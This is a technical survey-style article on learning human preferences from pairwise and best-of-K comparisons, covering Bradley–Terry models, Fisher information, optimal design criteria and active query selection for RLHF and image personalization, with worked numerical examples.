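# Learning Preferences over Images and Text from Few, Well-Chosen Questions

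## How choices between items become a model of preferences

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people like from the choices they make. Typically, a person looks at two pictures of a gate, both made by an image generator, and clicks on the one they prefer. A program records the click and shows two more pictures. After enough clicks, it fits a formula that predicts which of any two pictures the person would choose. Chatbot developers collect the same kind of data by having people choose between two answers to a question.

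A *query* is a set of *items*, such as images, prompts or a model's answers, from which a person chooses the one they prefer. Every query takes up human time, so the choice of queries matters. A program can draw them at random or use *active selection*, which means choosing queries whose answers are likely to be informative.

### Why comparisons, and what they cost

Choosing between two items can produce fewer errors than scoring each one, even though a score out of 100 can take a hundred values and a choice only two. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both methods on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 people either to type numbers or to pick the larger of two. They then converted the typed numbers into comparisons so that they could mark both groups the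 same way. People judging how much of a box a circle filled got the order wrong 18% of the time when they typed numbers and 6% when they compared. For distances between cities, the error rates were 46% and 17%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks.

Comparisons had the smallest advantage in error over scores on advertising taglines, a task close to pure taste. Taglines have no right answer, so Shah and colleagues counted how often people disagreed with each other, which was 31% of the time for scores and 29% for comparisons. They explain the overall pattern by arguing that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one, so a comparison is more than a score with detail removed, though it still carries only one bit. In their analysis, the error of both methods shrinks at the same rate as answers accumulate, and comparing is more accurate when its noise is low enough to make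 up for the missing detail.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests comparisons against scores more directly, using images. Fifteen experts both scored and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The experts made far more comparisons (45,900) than scores (3,750), but Zhao and colleagues report that the difference in agreement remained when they equalized the number of judgments. Agreement is an imperfect measure of taste, though, because two people may simply like different things. Comparisons also put paintings in order without showing how good the best one is.

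Scoring items one at a time can have advantages over comparing them. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can take less effort to give than a comparison, and that comparisons become more useful once the leading contenders are clear. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which is about language models as judges, warns that side-by-side judging can exaggerate unimportant differences in tone or style.

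How long an answer takes depends mostly on how long the items take to look at or read. In a small survey of paintings, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) measured 10.7 seconds for a comparative judgment and 27.3 for a direct rating. Judging a conversation took about 57 seconds in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), and choosing between two long answers to a deliberately hard question took 419 seconds in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Price estimates also differ. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, while *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives $1.30 to $1.55. The latter estimates that a preference label from a language model costs one to two cents, including the conversation.

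Many people can share the work of answering questions for a model of general preferences. *HPSv3* (2025), a general preference model for images, used 1.17 million comparisons. For a model of one person's taste, that person has to give every answer, and at 57 seconds each, a hundred answers take more than an hour and a half.

### From an item to a score

To predict choices between items nobody has compared yet, a program needs a numerical description of each item. It can use an *embedding*, the list of numbers by which a trained network represents an image or text. Similar items get similar embeddings. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings of 768 numbers from a version of CLIP, a network trained on images together with their captions. Embeddings from language models can be longer. *Reinforcement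 Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists sizes from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3.

The *preference vector*, written θ, is a list of weights of the same length. Multiply each number in an item's embedding by its weight, add up the results, and the sum is the item's score for this person. With φ(x) for the embedding of item x:

s(x) = θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x)

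A toy embedding might have two numbers, one for warm colours and one for fine detail, though the numbers in a real embedding don't have such simple names. Picture A has (0.9, 0.2) and picture B has (0.1, 0.6). A person with weights (2, 1.5) gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 1.1. The program is given the embeddings and has to work out the weights.

People do not always pick the item with the higher score, so the link from scores to choices is a probability. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes it a logistic function of the difference:

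P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

When the gap is 0, each picture has a 50% chance of being chosen. The gap of 1 between the two pictures gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. So even a program with the exact value of θ would mispredict about 27% of choices between pictures one point apart.

The formula uses only the gap between two items' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. As Liu and colleagues point out, choices can therefore reveal differences in score but never an absolute level. Doubling all the weights, however, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scoring item from 73% to 88%. The direction of θ therefore represents what the person likes, and its length represents how consistently they choose it.

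A query can also show more than two items. The *multinomial logit model* extends the Bradley–Terry model to choosing the best of K:

P(x_q is best) = e^s(x_q) / (e^s(x₁) + … + e^s(x_K))

If four images score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so their chances of being chosen are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With K = 2, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The formula also implies that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is on the screen. If only the first two images were shown, their chances would be 73% and 27%, which is the same ratio as 61 to 22, up to rounding. This is a strong assumption about people, and testing it requires their recorded choices.

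### Fitting the weights

The standard way to estimate θ is maximum likelihood: try out values of θ and keep the one under which the answers actually given were most probable. Schacht and colleagues, like many others, add a penalty on large weights:

θ̂ = the θ that maximizes Σᵢ log P(answer i | θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here θ̂ is the estimate, the sum runs over all the answers so far, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. For pairs, the calculation is a routine logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe each step of the fit as observed minus predicted. Suppose the current weights give A a 73% chance. If the person picks A, the weights move slightly in A's favour, in proportion to the remaining 0.27. If the person picks B, they move the other way in proportion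 to 0.73, so a more surprising answer changes the weights more.

The penalty, called *regularization*, matters most when there are few answers relative to the number of weights. In the simplest case, there is one weight and one answer, in which the person picks the first of two items that differ by 1. Without the penalty, a larger weight always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit and the predicted probability of the same choice next time approaches 100%. With λ = 0.1, the weight settles at about 1.63 and the probability is 84%. The probability falls to 60% with λ = 1 and to 51% with λ = 10, close to the 50% the model would predict with no answers. The penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any answers, that each weight is probably near zero, with a variance of 1/λ. If λ is too small, the model fits noise in the answers, while too large a λ makes it understate real preferences.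 The usual remedy is to try several values and keep the one that best predicts answers left out of the fit.

However, regularization cannot reveal preferences that the queries didn't test. Each answer to a pair moves the estimate only along the difference between the two embeddings. Sixty answers can therefore inform the estimate in at most 60 of CLIP's 768 dimensions, and the penalty holds it at zero in every remaining direction. If a person cares a great deal about lighting but no query varied it, no choice of λ will reveal that preference. Comparing two pictures with nearly the same embedding also provides little information. The *Fisher information* matrix measures how precisely a set of queries can determine preferences in each direction, and much of active selection consists of choosing queries that make this matrix large by some chosen measure.

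### When the items are too many to list

In its oldest uses, the Bradley–Terry model gave each chess player or sports team its own score without using embeddings, so a player who had never played had no score. This works for a few hundred items, but it doesn't work for a *structured item*, one built from parts in sequence, such as a prompt made of tokens or the image generated from it.

Schacht and colleagues compose their prompts from six slots: basic subject, ambience, style, composition, lighting and detail. Each slot takes one token, which here means a whole word or phrase. If every slot offered 100 tokens, there would be 100⁶ = 10¹² possible prompts and about 5 × 10²³ pairs of prompts. Checking every pair at a million per second would take about 16 billion years. Their actual vocabulary has about 5,000 tokens in total, compared with 600 in this example.

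The preference vector has 768 weights however many prompts there are, and once fitted it scores every prompt, including those no person has seen. This removes only half of the difficulty, because a program still cannot find the most informative query by rating every candidate.

Schacht and colleagues avoid this problem with *exploration policies*, rules that build an item step by step. In the example above, a policy needs one probability for each token in each slot, or 600 numbers, which determine the probability of each of the 10¹² prompts. With four images to a query and one policy for each, the program tunes 2,400 numbers without listing every prompt. A language model, which adds one token at a time to an answer, can also be treated as an exploration policy, as can an image generator that removes noise from a picture over many steps.

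Each question shows rendered images, but the model is fitted using the CLIP embedding of the prompt behind each image. Details that the image generator adds beyond the prompt, such as a badly drawn hand or an unusually good sky, can influence the choice, but the model can only treat their effect as noise.

### Where the queries come from, and when

Picking from a *pool* means choosing queries from an existing list. For example, a company might have 100,000 stored pairs of chatbot answers and enough money to label 1,000 of them. The program can rate every pair, but it can do no better than the best pairs on the list. *Query synthesis* creates new items, as Schacht and colleagues do with their prompts. It can produce combinations that no list contains, but it needs a way to search a space too large to enumerate, and it may produce items that look strange or are hard for people to judge.

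Whether the program draws queries from a pool or synthesizes them, it can choose them all before the first answer comes in (a *fixed design*) or use earlier answers to choose later queries (*adaptive selection*). One adaptive rule that Liu and colleagues describe is to ask next about the pair whose difference in score is currently most uncertain.

Adaptive selection is appealing because how informative a query is depends on θ. We learn almost nothing from a pair when the person's choice is predictable, and which choices are predictable differs from person to person. But adaptation takes computing time between clicks. The design calculation of Schacht and colleagues ran for about ten minutes on one data-centre graphics chip, which is fine if done once beforehand but too long to wait after every click. The adaptive variant they outline therefore collects a batch of answers, refits θ and only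 then designs the next batch.

A fixed design can also be reused. The method in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gathers items without any information about the rewards they will later help to learn, so the same items can be used to learn many reward functions. For personalization, this suggests giving all users the same questionnaire, though one that works well on average may work poorly for a person with unusual taste.

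All of these methods prioritize learning the person's preferences. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, contrasts them with a service that has to please its users while it learns about them. Such a service has reason to keep showing pictures the person will probably like, even when a less attractive pair would provide more information.

### From a model of preferences to a generator

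The fitted preference vector is the simplest kind of *reward model*, a model that predicts how highly a person would score an item. For chatbots, developers usually replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the whole network on pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model can guide an image or text generator without changing it. For example, Schacht and colleagues add the style tokens that θ̂ scores highest to a plain prompt such as "A photo of a gate". Developers can also use a reward model to train a language model through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted reward, minus a penalty for differing from the original model. Without the penalty, training tends to favor answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes.

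*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the penalized training just described. If π(y|x) is the probability that the ideally trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, then

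reward(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

where β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers to the same prompt share the last term, so it drops out of the difference, and the difference is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. A developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and adjust the network until the recorded choices become likely. Say training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. With β = 0.5 the implied gap in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, and the implied chance of the recorded choice is 67%.

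DPO is thus the same maximum-likelihood fit, but it adjusts the weights of an entire language model instead of 768 weights on a fixed embedding. That makes it harder to calculate in advance what we would learn from a query. For such networks, methods for choosing queries often treat the reward model as roughly linear near its current state, but Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how good that approximation is.

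## How much a question can teach

A query is informative when people with different preferences would answer it differently. The Fisher information measures this by how quickly the answer probabilities change as θ changes.

### The information in one pair

Let z be the difference between the embeddings of A and B, and let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that the person picks A. Let y be 1 if they pick A and 0 if they pick B. The log-likelihood of one answer is

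log P(y | θ) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A small change in θ changes p at the rate p(1 − p)z, so the first derivative simplifies to (y − p)z, the same "observed minus predicted" step that fits the weights. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where the answer y no longer appears. The Fisher information is minus the expected value of this second derivative:

I(θ) = p(1 − p) zzᵀ

Since y has dropped out, a program can calculate the information before anyone answers, as long as it has a value for θ.

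The matrix zzᵀ shows which weights the answer gives information about. The toy pictures from earlier differ by z = (0.8, −0.4), so the diagonal of zzᵀ is 0.64 for warm colours and 0.16 for fine detail. Considered separately, the weight on warm colours gets four times as much information as the weight on fine detail. But a single answer cannot separate their effects, because adding 1 to the weight on warm colours and 2 to the weight on fine detail would leave the gap in scores, and therefore the prediction, unchanged.

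The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. With z fixed, it is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a case like p = 0.99 to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player.

Information from separate answers adds up. With many answers, the maximum-likelihood estimate scatters around the true θ with a covariance close to the inverse of the total information. For a single weight and 100 answers to pairs with z = 1, the total information is 25 if p = 0.5 each time, which gives a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. If p = 0.99 each time, the total is 0.99 and the standard error is about 1. This is a large-sample result, so it is only a guide when sixty answers from one person are used to estimate 768 weights. The estimate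 then depends heavily on the penalty on large weights, which adds λ to the information in every direction.

### Why near-ties are not always best

Stanford's course slides on choosing queries reduce all this to the advice to measure where uncertainty is highest. They introduce it with the Rasch model of exams, in which the chance p of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Changing an exam question's difficulty changes only p, so p = 0.5 is best for exam questions.

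Pictures are different, because the easiest way to create a near-tie is to show two similar pictures, and that shrinks z as well. Suppose there is one weight θ and we can make z as long as we like. The information is z²p(1 − p). Writing u = θz for the gap in scores, this equals u²p(1 − p)/θ², and since θ does not depend on the query, the best gap is the one that maximizes u²p(1 − p). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

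2/u + (1 − 2p) = 0, or u(2p − 1) = 2

At u = 2.4, p is about 0.917, and 2.4 × 0.834 is 2.00. The most informative pair is therefore one where the person picks the higher-scoring item about 92% of the time.

| Gap in scores, u | p | p(1 − p) | u²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
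| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.166 |

The best gap provides about 176 times as much information as the near-tie in the first row. Even a gap of 5, where the answer is almost certain, provides far more than the near-tie.

With more than one weight, two items can have very different embeddings and still score about the same. For the person with weights (2, 1.5), a picture that is 0.6 warmer and 0.8 less detailed than another has the same score, so p = 0.5 even though the embeddings are one unit apart. Doubling the difference keeps the scores equal and quadruples the information. Shen and colleagues therefore look for pairs with a large embedding difference and an uncertain outcome.

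However, these ties only reveal how the person trades warmth against detail. They provide no information about the length of θ, which represents how consistently the person chooses, because a tie stays a tie when θ gets longer. To learn the length, we need pairs with a clear gap. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, found a way to control the gap in marketing surveys. Her designs resemble standard ones but use one attribute, such as price, to adjust the choice probabilities. Two products could differ widely in everything else, and their prices could then be set to bring p to the desired value.

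In practice, embeddings limit how long z can be. If every embedding has length 1, z has length at most 2, so the gap is at most twice the length of θ. For a person whose θ is shorter than 1.2, no pair reaches a gap of 2.4, so a longer z in any given direction is always more informative. The calculation also assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model equally well on easy and hard questions, which only studies with people can check.

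### Pairs, best-of-four choices and rankings

For a choice of the best of K items, let v_q be the embedding of item q and p_q its chance of being chosen under the multinomial logit model. Schacht and colleagues derive the information as

I(θ) = Σ_q p_q v_q v_qᵀ − v̄v̄ᵀ, where v̄ = Σ_q p_q v_q

This is the covariance matrix of the chosen item's embedding. It measures how widely a person's choices would spread across the embedding space if they could answer the same query afresh many times. The spread is zero when the items are identical or when one of them is always chosen. For K = 2, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

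To compare query sizes, suppose the K embeddings are orthonormal (each has length 1 and all are at right angles to each other) and every item is equally likely to win. The trace of the matrix, the sum of its diagonal, gives the total information over all directions. The first term contributes 1 and the second subtracts the squared length of v̄, which is 1/K, so the trace is 1 − 1/K. The total is 0.5 for two items, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten, and it stays below 1 however many items are added.

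A best-of-four choice also spreads its information across more directions, providing 0.25 in each of three, while a pair provides 0.5 in one. Splitting the same four images into two pairs provides 0.5 in each of two directions, for a total of 1 rather than 0.75, but requires a second click. Showing four images at once therefore yields more information per click but less per image viewed. The click matters more for pictures that people take in at a glance, but reading takes most of the time for long chatbot answers, so the advantage of showing four at once largely disappears.

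A full ranking gives more information. If people rank four items by picking the best, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two, and each choice follows the multinomial logit model, the traces add up to 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.92.

Another way to compare these formats is to count bits. An answer that rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities provides one bit of information, so a query with n possible answers can provide at most log₂ n bits.

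| Query | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Trace of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 1.92 |

Real answers give less information than these maximums, which are reached only when all answers look equally likely beforehand and the person's preferences determine the answer without noise. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that learn from comparisons, works with all three formats and chooses queries actively because each comparison gives little information. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend query design to whole lists of items, which people can either score or rank.

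The ceilings also show how little a short questionnaire can achieve. If each of CLIP's 768 weights is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, learning the signs alone takes 768 bits, or at least 384 best-of-four answers. A program that gets only sixty answers therefore has to prioritize the most useful information.

### Choosing what to make precise

The Fisher information is a matrix, and often neither of two matrices is clearly larger than the other. Suppose one set of queries yields information of 10 about the weight on warm colours and 1 about the weight on fine detail, while another yields 4 and 2. The first set is better for colour and the second for detail. *Optimal experimental design* resolves this by choosing a single number to optimize. Most such numbers are computed from the inverse of the information matrix, Σ, which approximates the covariance of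 the estimate. We can picture Σ as an ellipsoid of plausible values of θ, long in the directions we know little about.

- The D-criterion makes the volume of the ellipsoid small, by maximizing the determinant of the information.
- The A-criterion makes the average variance of the weights small. This is the same as minimizing the trace of Σ.
- The V-criterion makes the average variance of the predicted scores small over a chosen set of items.
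- The G-criterion, in its usual form, makes the largest variance of any predicted score in a set small.

The two sets of queries show how much the choice matters. For V, suppose the items we care about vary only in colour. For G, suppose we want to predict two items, one that varies by one unit only in colour and another that varies by one unit only in detail.

| Criterion | Quantity to make small | Information 10 and 1 | Information 4 and 2 | Better set |
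|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 / determinant | 0.10 | 0.125 | First |
| A | Sum of variances | 1.10 | 0.75 | Second |
| V | Average variance of scores | 0.10 | 0.25 | First |
| G | Largest variance of a score | 1.00 | 0.50 | Second |

D suits a model whose eventual use is still open. Rescaling a coordinate of the embedding never changes which design is best under D, but it can under A. A is therefore a natural choice when the weights themselves are of interest and share a common scale, which is rarely true of an embedding's coordinates. V suits a known application. Schacht and colleagues use it in their main image experiments, with a set built from embeddings of the base prompts they want to personalize, so the queries avoid directions that are irrelevant to those prompts. G is appropriate when one badly predicted item could do harm, for example when a program will show only the highest-scoring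 picture, which might rank first only because its score was overestimated.

Stanford's glossary also lists an E-criterion, which targets uncertainty in the least certain direction, whether or not any real item varies along it. When the only goal is to find the best item on a fixed list, an instance-dependent criterion can focus the questions on distinguishing the top candidates.

In research on language models, D is a common choice. Shen and colleagues prefer it because, unlike A, it requires no matrix inversion and, unlike G, no list of items to predict. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also presents it as a principled alternative to rules of thumb for choosing pairs. When a program chooses one pair at a time, the gain in the logarithm of the determinant has a simple form, given in Stanford's slides:

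gain = log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀΣz)

The quantity zᵀΣz is our current variance about the gap between the two scores. A long z increases it, but only in directions where Σ is still large, so repeating a question teaches us less each time. For example, if a single weight has variance 1 and we keep asking about a tied pair with z = 2, each answer adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the information. The total goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, and the gains are log 2, log 1.5 and log 1.33, or 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29. This is why D-optimal selection tends to produce varied queries without a separate rule for variety.

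Choosing a whole batch is harder because there are so many possible subsets. Shen and colleagues approximate the best batch. For each pair, they calculate how much the determinant for the whole pool would change if that pair counted slightly less, then take the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it rates each pair against the pool rather than against the other pairs in the batch. Two near-duplicates with high ratings can both be chosen, so the method loses some of the variety that makes D attractive.

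### Uncertainty about the answer and about the person

Mutual information measures how much we expect an answer to reduce our uncertainty about θ. It starts from entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. A 50/50 answer has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90/10 answer has 0.47. For a query, the mutual information is

entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if we knew θ

The first term is our total uncertainty about what the person will click. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew their preferences perfectly, because people do not always choose the same way. The difference between the two is how much we can learn about the person from their answer.

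A person shown two identical pictures is equally likely to pick either, so the first term is 1 bit. This holds for every possible θ, so the second term is also 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. In another query, two hypotheses about the person are equally likely, and they pick A 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. The average is again 50/50, so the first term is still 1 bit. Knowing which hypothesis was true would leave only 0.47 bits, so the query provides about 0.53 bits. A program that looked only at its predicted probability of 50% could not distinguish these two queries. Asking the second one again would add about 0.21 bits, since the first answer has already made one hypothesis much more likely.

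Shen and colleagues describe several selection rules that account for only part of this. *Entropy sampling* picks the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, so it would rate two identical items highest. Another rule picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in score, which makes more sense for finding good answers than for estimating θ. A third maximizes the determinant of the sum of zzᵀ and does not use the predictions. The D-criterion uses both z and p, and it rates identical items at zero because z is zero.

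D is closely related to mutual information. If our uncertainty about θ is Gaussian, its entropy depends on the logarithm of the determinant of Σ, so reducing one reduces the other. The D-gain for a single pair is then twice the expected information, measured with natural logarithms. This approximation can fail early on, when we know little, because it treats a click as a noisy measurement of the gap, but a click measures only the gap's sign. For example, if p = 0.5 and the variance of the gap is 60, half the D-gain is ½ log₂(1 + 0.25 × 60) = 2 bits, whereas a choice between two items can provide at most 1 bit.

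Exact mutual information avoids this error but requires averaging over the possible values of θ for every candidate query. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) reports an earlier experimental comparison of four criteria, in which mutual information performed best but was intractable, and D was a close second. That result helps explain D's popularity, but it provides little evidence about queries that a program composes itself, because it concerns comparisons from a fixed set.

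Mutual information is easier to use with one person and a small number of options. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) studies a single user who repeatedly picks a favourite from a small set. The program uses the earlier answers to choose each new set, so as to reduce the entropy of its probability distribution over the user's preferences.

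### Designing queries before θ is known

The information in a query depends on p, and p depends on θ, which is what we are trying to learn. There are three usual ways to deal with this circularity.

One approach is to start with a prior, a probability distribution over plausible values of θ, perhaps taken from previous users. A fully Bayesian D-optimal design calculates the log-determinant of the information matrix for each possible θ and averages the results. Another method needs less computation because it averages the information matrices first and takes a single determinant. *Optimal Designs for 2^k Factorial Experiments with Binary Response* (2011) studies yes-or-no outcomes when each of k factors has two settings. It reports that designs from the second method were easy to compute and very good substitutes for the fully Bayesian ones.

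A prior's usefulness depends on its quality. Ferrini and Scarpa used estimates from a real choice experiment to simulate surveys about rural landscapes. They compared four designs, both when the assumed choice model was correct and when it was not. D-optimal designs looked promising, especially Bayesian ones with an informative prior. A program estimating 768 unknown weights for a new user may have no such prior.

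Schacht and colleagues instead guess that each of the K items has probability 1/K. This removes θ from the formula, which makes a fixed design possible. It also lets them express the information through visitation measures, the probabilities with which their exploration policies reach each step of a prompt. They argue that averaging over a prior for every possible set of items would take too much computation, and that the guess is reasonable when the items are diverse and none has an obvious advantage.

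For pairs, the neutral guess of p = 0.5 exactly matches the average of p under any prior that is symmetric around zero. But the information depends on the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 minus the variance of p. Suppose half of all users would pick A with a probability of 95% and the other half with a probability of 5%. The average p is 0.5, but p(1 − p) is 0.0475 for every user, so the neutral guess, which gives 0.25, overstates the information by a factor of about five.

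The error grows with the gap in scores. At a gap of 1, the neutral guess is 0.25, slightly above the true value of 0.197. At a gap of 5, it overstates the information almost 38-fold. A longer z always looks better under this guess, because the formula ignores that answers become more predictable as the items grow further apart. For pairs, using the guess in effect means maximizing the determinant of the sum of zzᵀ without using predictions. This works best for people with mild or inconsistent preferences, and may result in too many questions with obvious answers for someone with strong tastes.

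The remaining option is to learn in batches, as in the adaptive variant that Schacht and colleagues outline. The first batch uses the neutral guess, and later ones use probabilities calculated from the latest estimate of θ. Shen and colleagues describe a version that also adds the information from all previous answers before choosing new pairs. Without that information, the questions in a new batch can repeat directions that an earlier batch covered.

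Batches depend on sensible early estimates. If the penalty on large weights is too heavy, the second batch resembles another neutral design. If it is too light, the program may skip useful pairs because its predictions for them are overconfident, and without those answers there is little chance of correcting the mistake. Mixing some random pairs into each batch is a simple precaution.

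## Guarantees when questions come from a fixed list

A guarantee is a theorem that bounds a program's error after a given number of answers. It typically states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after T answers is at most ε. Solving for T gives the *label complexity*, the number of answers needed to reach an error of ε with that probability. Most of the theorems below concern queries chosen from a pool.

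These guarantees usually assume that a person's score for an item is exactly a weighted sum of its embedding's coordinates, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or another known rule. They also assume independent noise in each answer, so asking about the same pair twice is like tossing the same weighted coin twice. This last assumption is hard to believe for a single person, who will probably remember their first answer and repeat it. It is easier to defend when each repetition goes to a different member of a large group and the aim is to learn the group's average preference.

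A *worst-case* bound has to hold for the hardest θ and the hardest list of a given size. An *instance-dependent* bound varies with the actual list and θ, so it is smaller when the problem is easier.

### A case where random selection fails

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) consider a list of N prompts, each with several possible answers. The program asks people to compare answers, fits θ, and then gives each prompt the answer with the highest fitted score. Their error measure, the *suboptimality gap*, is the largest difference over all prompts between the true score of the best answer and the true score of the program's answer.

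They prove in their first theorem that, for some problems, drawing prompts uniformly at random leaves a constant suboptimality gap with high probability. They construct a problem in which every prompt has two answers and every embedding has two numbers. The difference between the two answers' embeddings is z = (1, 0) for all but one of the prompts, and z = (−0.5, 0.87) for the remaining prompt. The true preference vector is θ = α(0.5, 0.87), where α is its length, so the first answer is better by α/2 on every prompt.

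If the T random draws never hit the unusual prompt and people pick the better answer every time, the best-fitting vector of length at most α is (α, 0), which gets all the ordinary prompts right and the unusual one wrong. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), so people choose the better answer with probability 1 − 1/N each time. Both conditions then hold with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 500 draws, there is at least a 90% chance that the program picks an answer 9.2 points worse than the best one on the unusual prompt.

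A single question about the unusual prompt would prevent this. If the program asks about one ordinary prompt and the unusual one, and both answers favour the better item, the best-fitting vector is exactly θ.

The theorem shows that random selection can fail badly, but it requires far fewer answers than prompts and people who choose the better answer 99.99% of the time. The suboptimality gap also measures the loss on only the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss in the example is less than 0.001 points, so a company interested in average quality would hardly notice it. The example matters more when rare cases are important, such as a few medical questions in a large set of general ones.

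### The guarantee for active preference optimization

Das and colleagues propose a selection rule called *active preference optimization* (APO). After every question, APO refits θ and calculates √(zᵀH⁻¹z) for every pair of answers to every prompt, where H is the Fisher information from the questions so far plus the usual λ in every direction. This is roughly the standard error of the gap between the two answers' scores, and APO asks next about the pair with the largest value. In the example above, all pairs tie for the first question. The second question is about whichever kind of prompt the first one missed, so APO reaches the unusual prompt within two questions.

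Their second theorem states that, with high probability, the suboptimality gap of APO is at most of the order of

d √(κ/T)

This leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on the longest θ the analysis allows. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Here d is the number of weights, and κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs and all allowed θ. It is about 9.5 if no gap in scores can exceed 2, and about 150 if gaps can reach 5. Das and colleagues believe the factor √κ is unavoidable because they bound the error in the scores themselves, which are hard to estimate when people's choices are nearly certain.

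The bound is too loose for planning a questionnaire. With 768 weights, gaps of at most 2 and a target error of 0.5, it requires more than 22 million answers, even if the omitted factors are all 1. It is also uninformative for the example with the unusual prompt, where κ is about 100 million, so the bound falls below 9.2 points only after about 4.7 million answers on a list of 10,000 prompts. Together, the two theorems therefore do not show that APO beats random selection on any one problem, although the direct calculation shows that it does in that example.

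In the published version of the paper, Das and colleagues (2025) add a lower bound of order d/√T on the suboptimality gap when the possible answers form a d-dimensional hypercube. APO matches this bound except for a logarithmic factor and the factor from κ, so there is little room for a better rule on the hardest problems.

In their experiments, Das and colleagues reduce computation by replacing H with the plain sum of zzᵀ, which ignores the predicted probabilities. They state that the proof still works with this change. This version also picks its queries in batches, so it has the same risk of near-duplicates as the batch method of Shen and colleagues.

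### What other worst-case bounds measure

Several other papers prove bounds for active selection, but they measure different errors. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta and colleagues, 2023) also bounds a suboptimality gap. According to Das and colleagues, its method picks only one of the two answers adaptively and draws the other at random, and its gap compares the program's choice with the answer most likely to beat a random alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is also the answer with the highest score. But Mehta and colleagues assume that the chance of beating a random alternative is a weighted sum of the embedding, an assumption that Bradley–Terry choices generally violate. Their bound also grows with κ instead of √κ, so at κ = 150 it is about 12 times larger, which corresponds to 150 times as many answers for the same error.

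*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) compares these results with three others. Scheid and colleagues (2024) treat the problem as finding the best item and bound how far the final pick falls short of it. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose designs cover whole lists of items, fix their D-optimal queries in advance and measure errors in the resulting ranking. Kveton and colleagues (2025) work with DPO and bound the error in the log-odds of each choice. Zhao and Jun give d/√T as the typical rate in this literature and note that it is the same for easy and hard problems of the same size.

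They also object to the suboptimality gap as a goal. If a prompt has three answers, a reward model that finds the best one has a gap of zero even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order. Such mistakes can matter because training a language model uses the reward model's scores for many answers, good and bad.

### Getting the sign right for every pair

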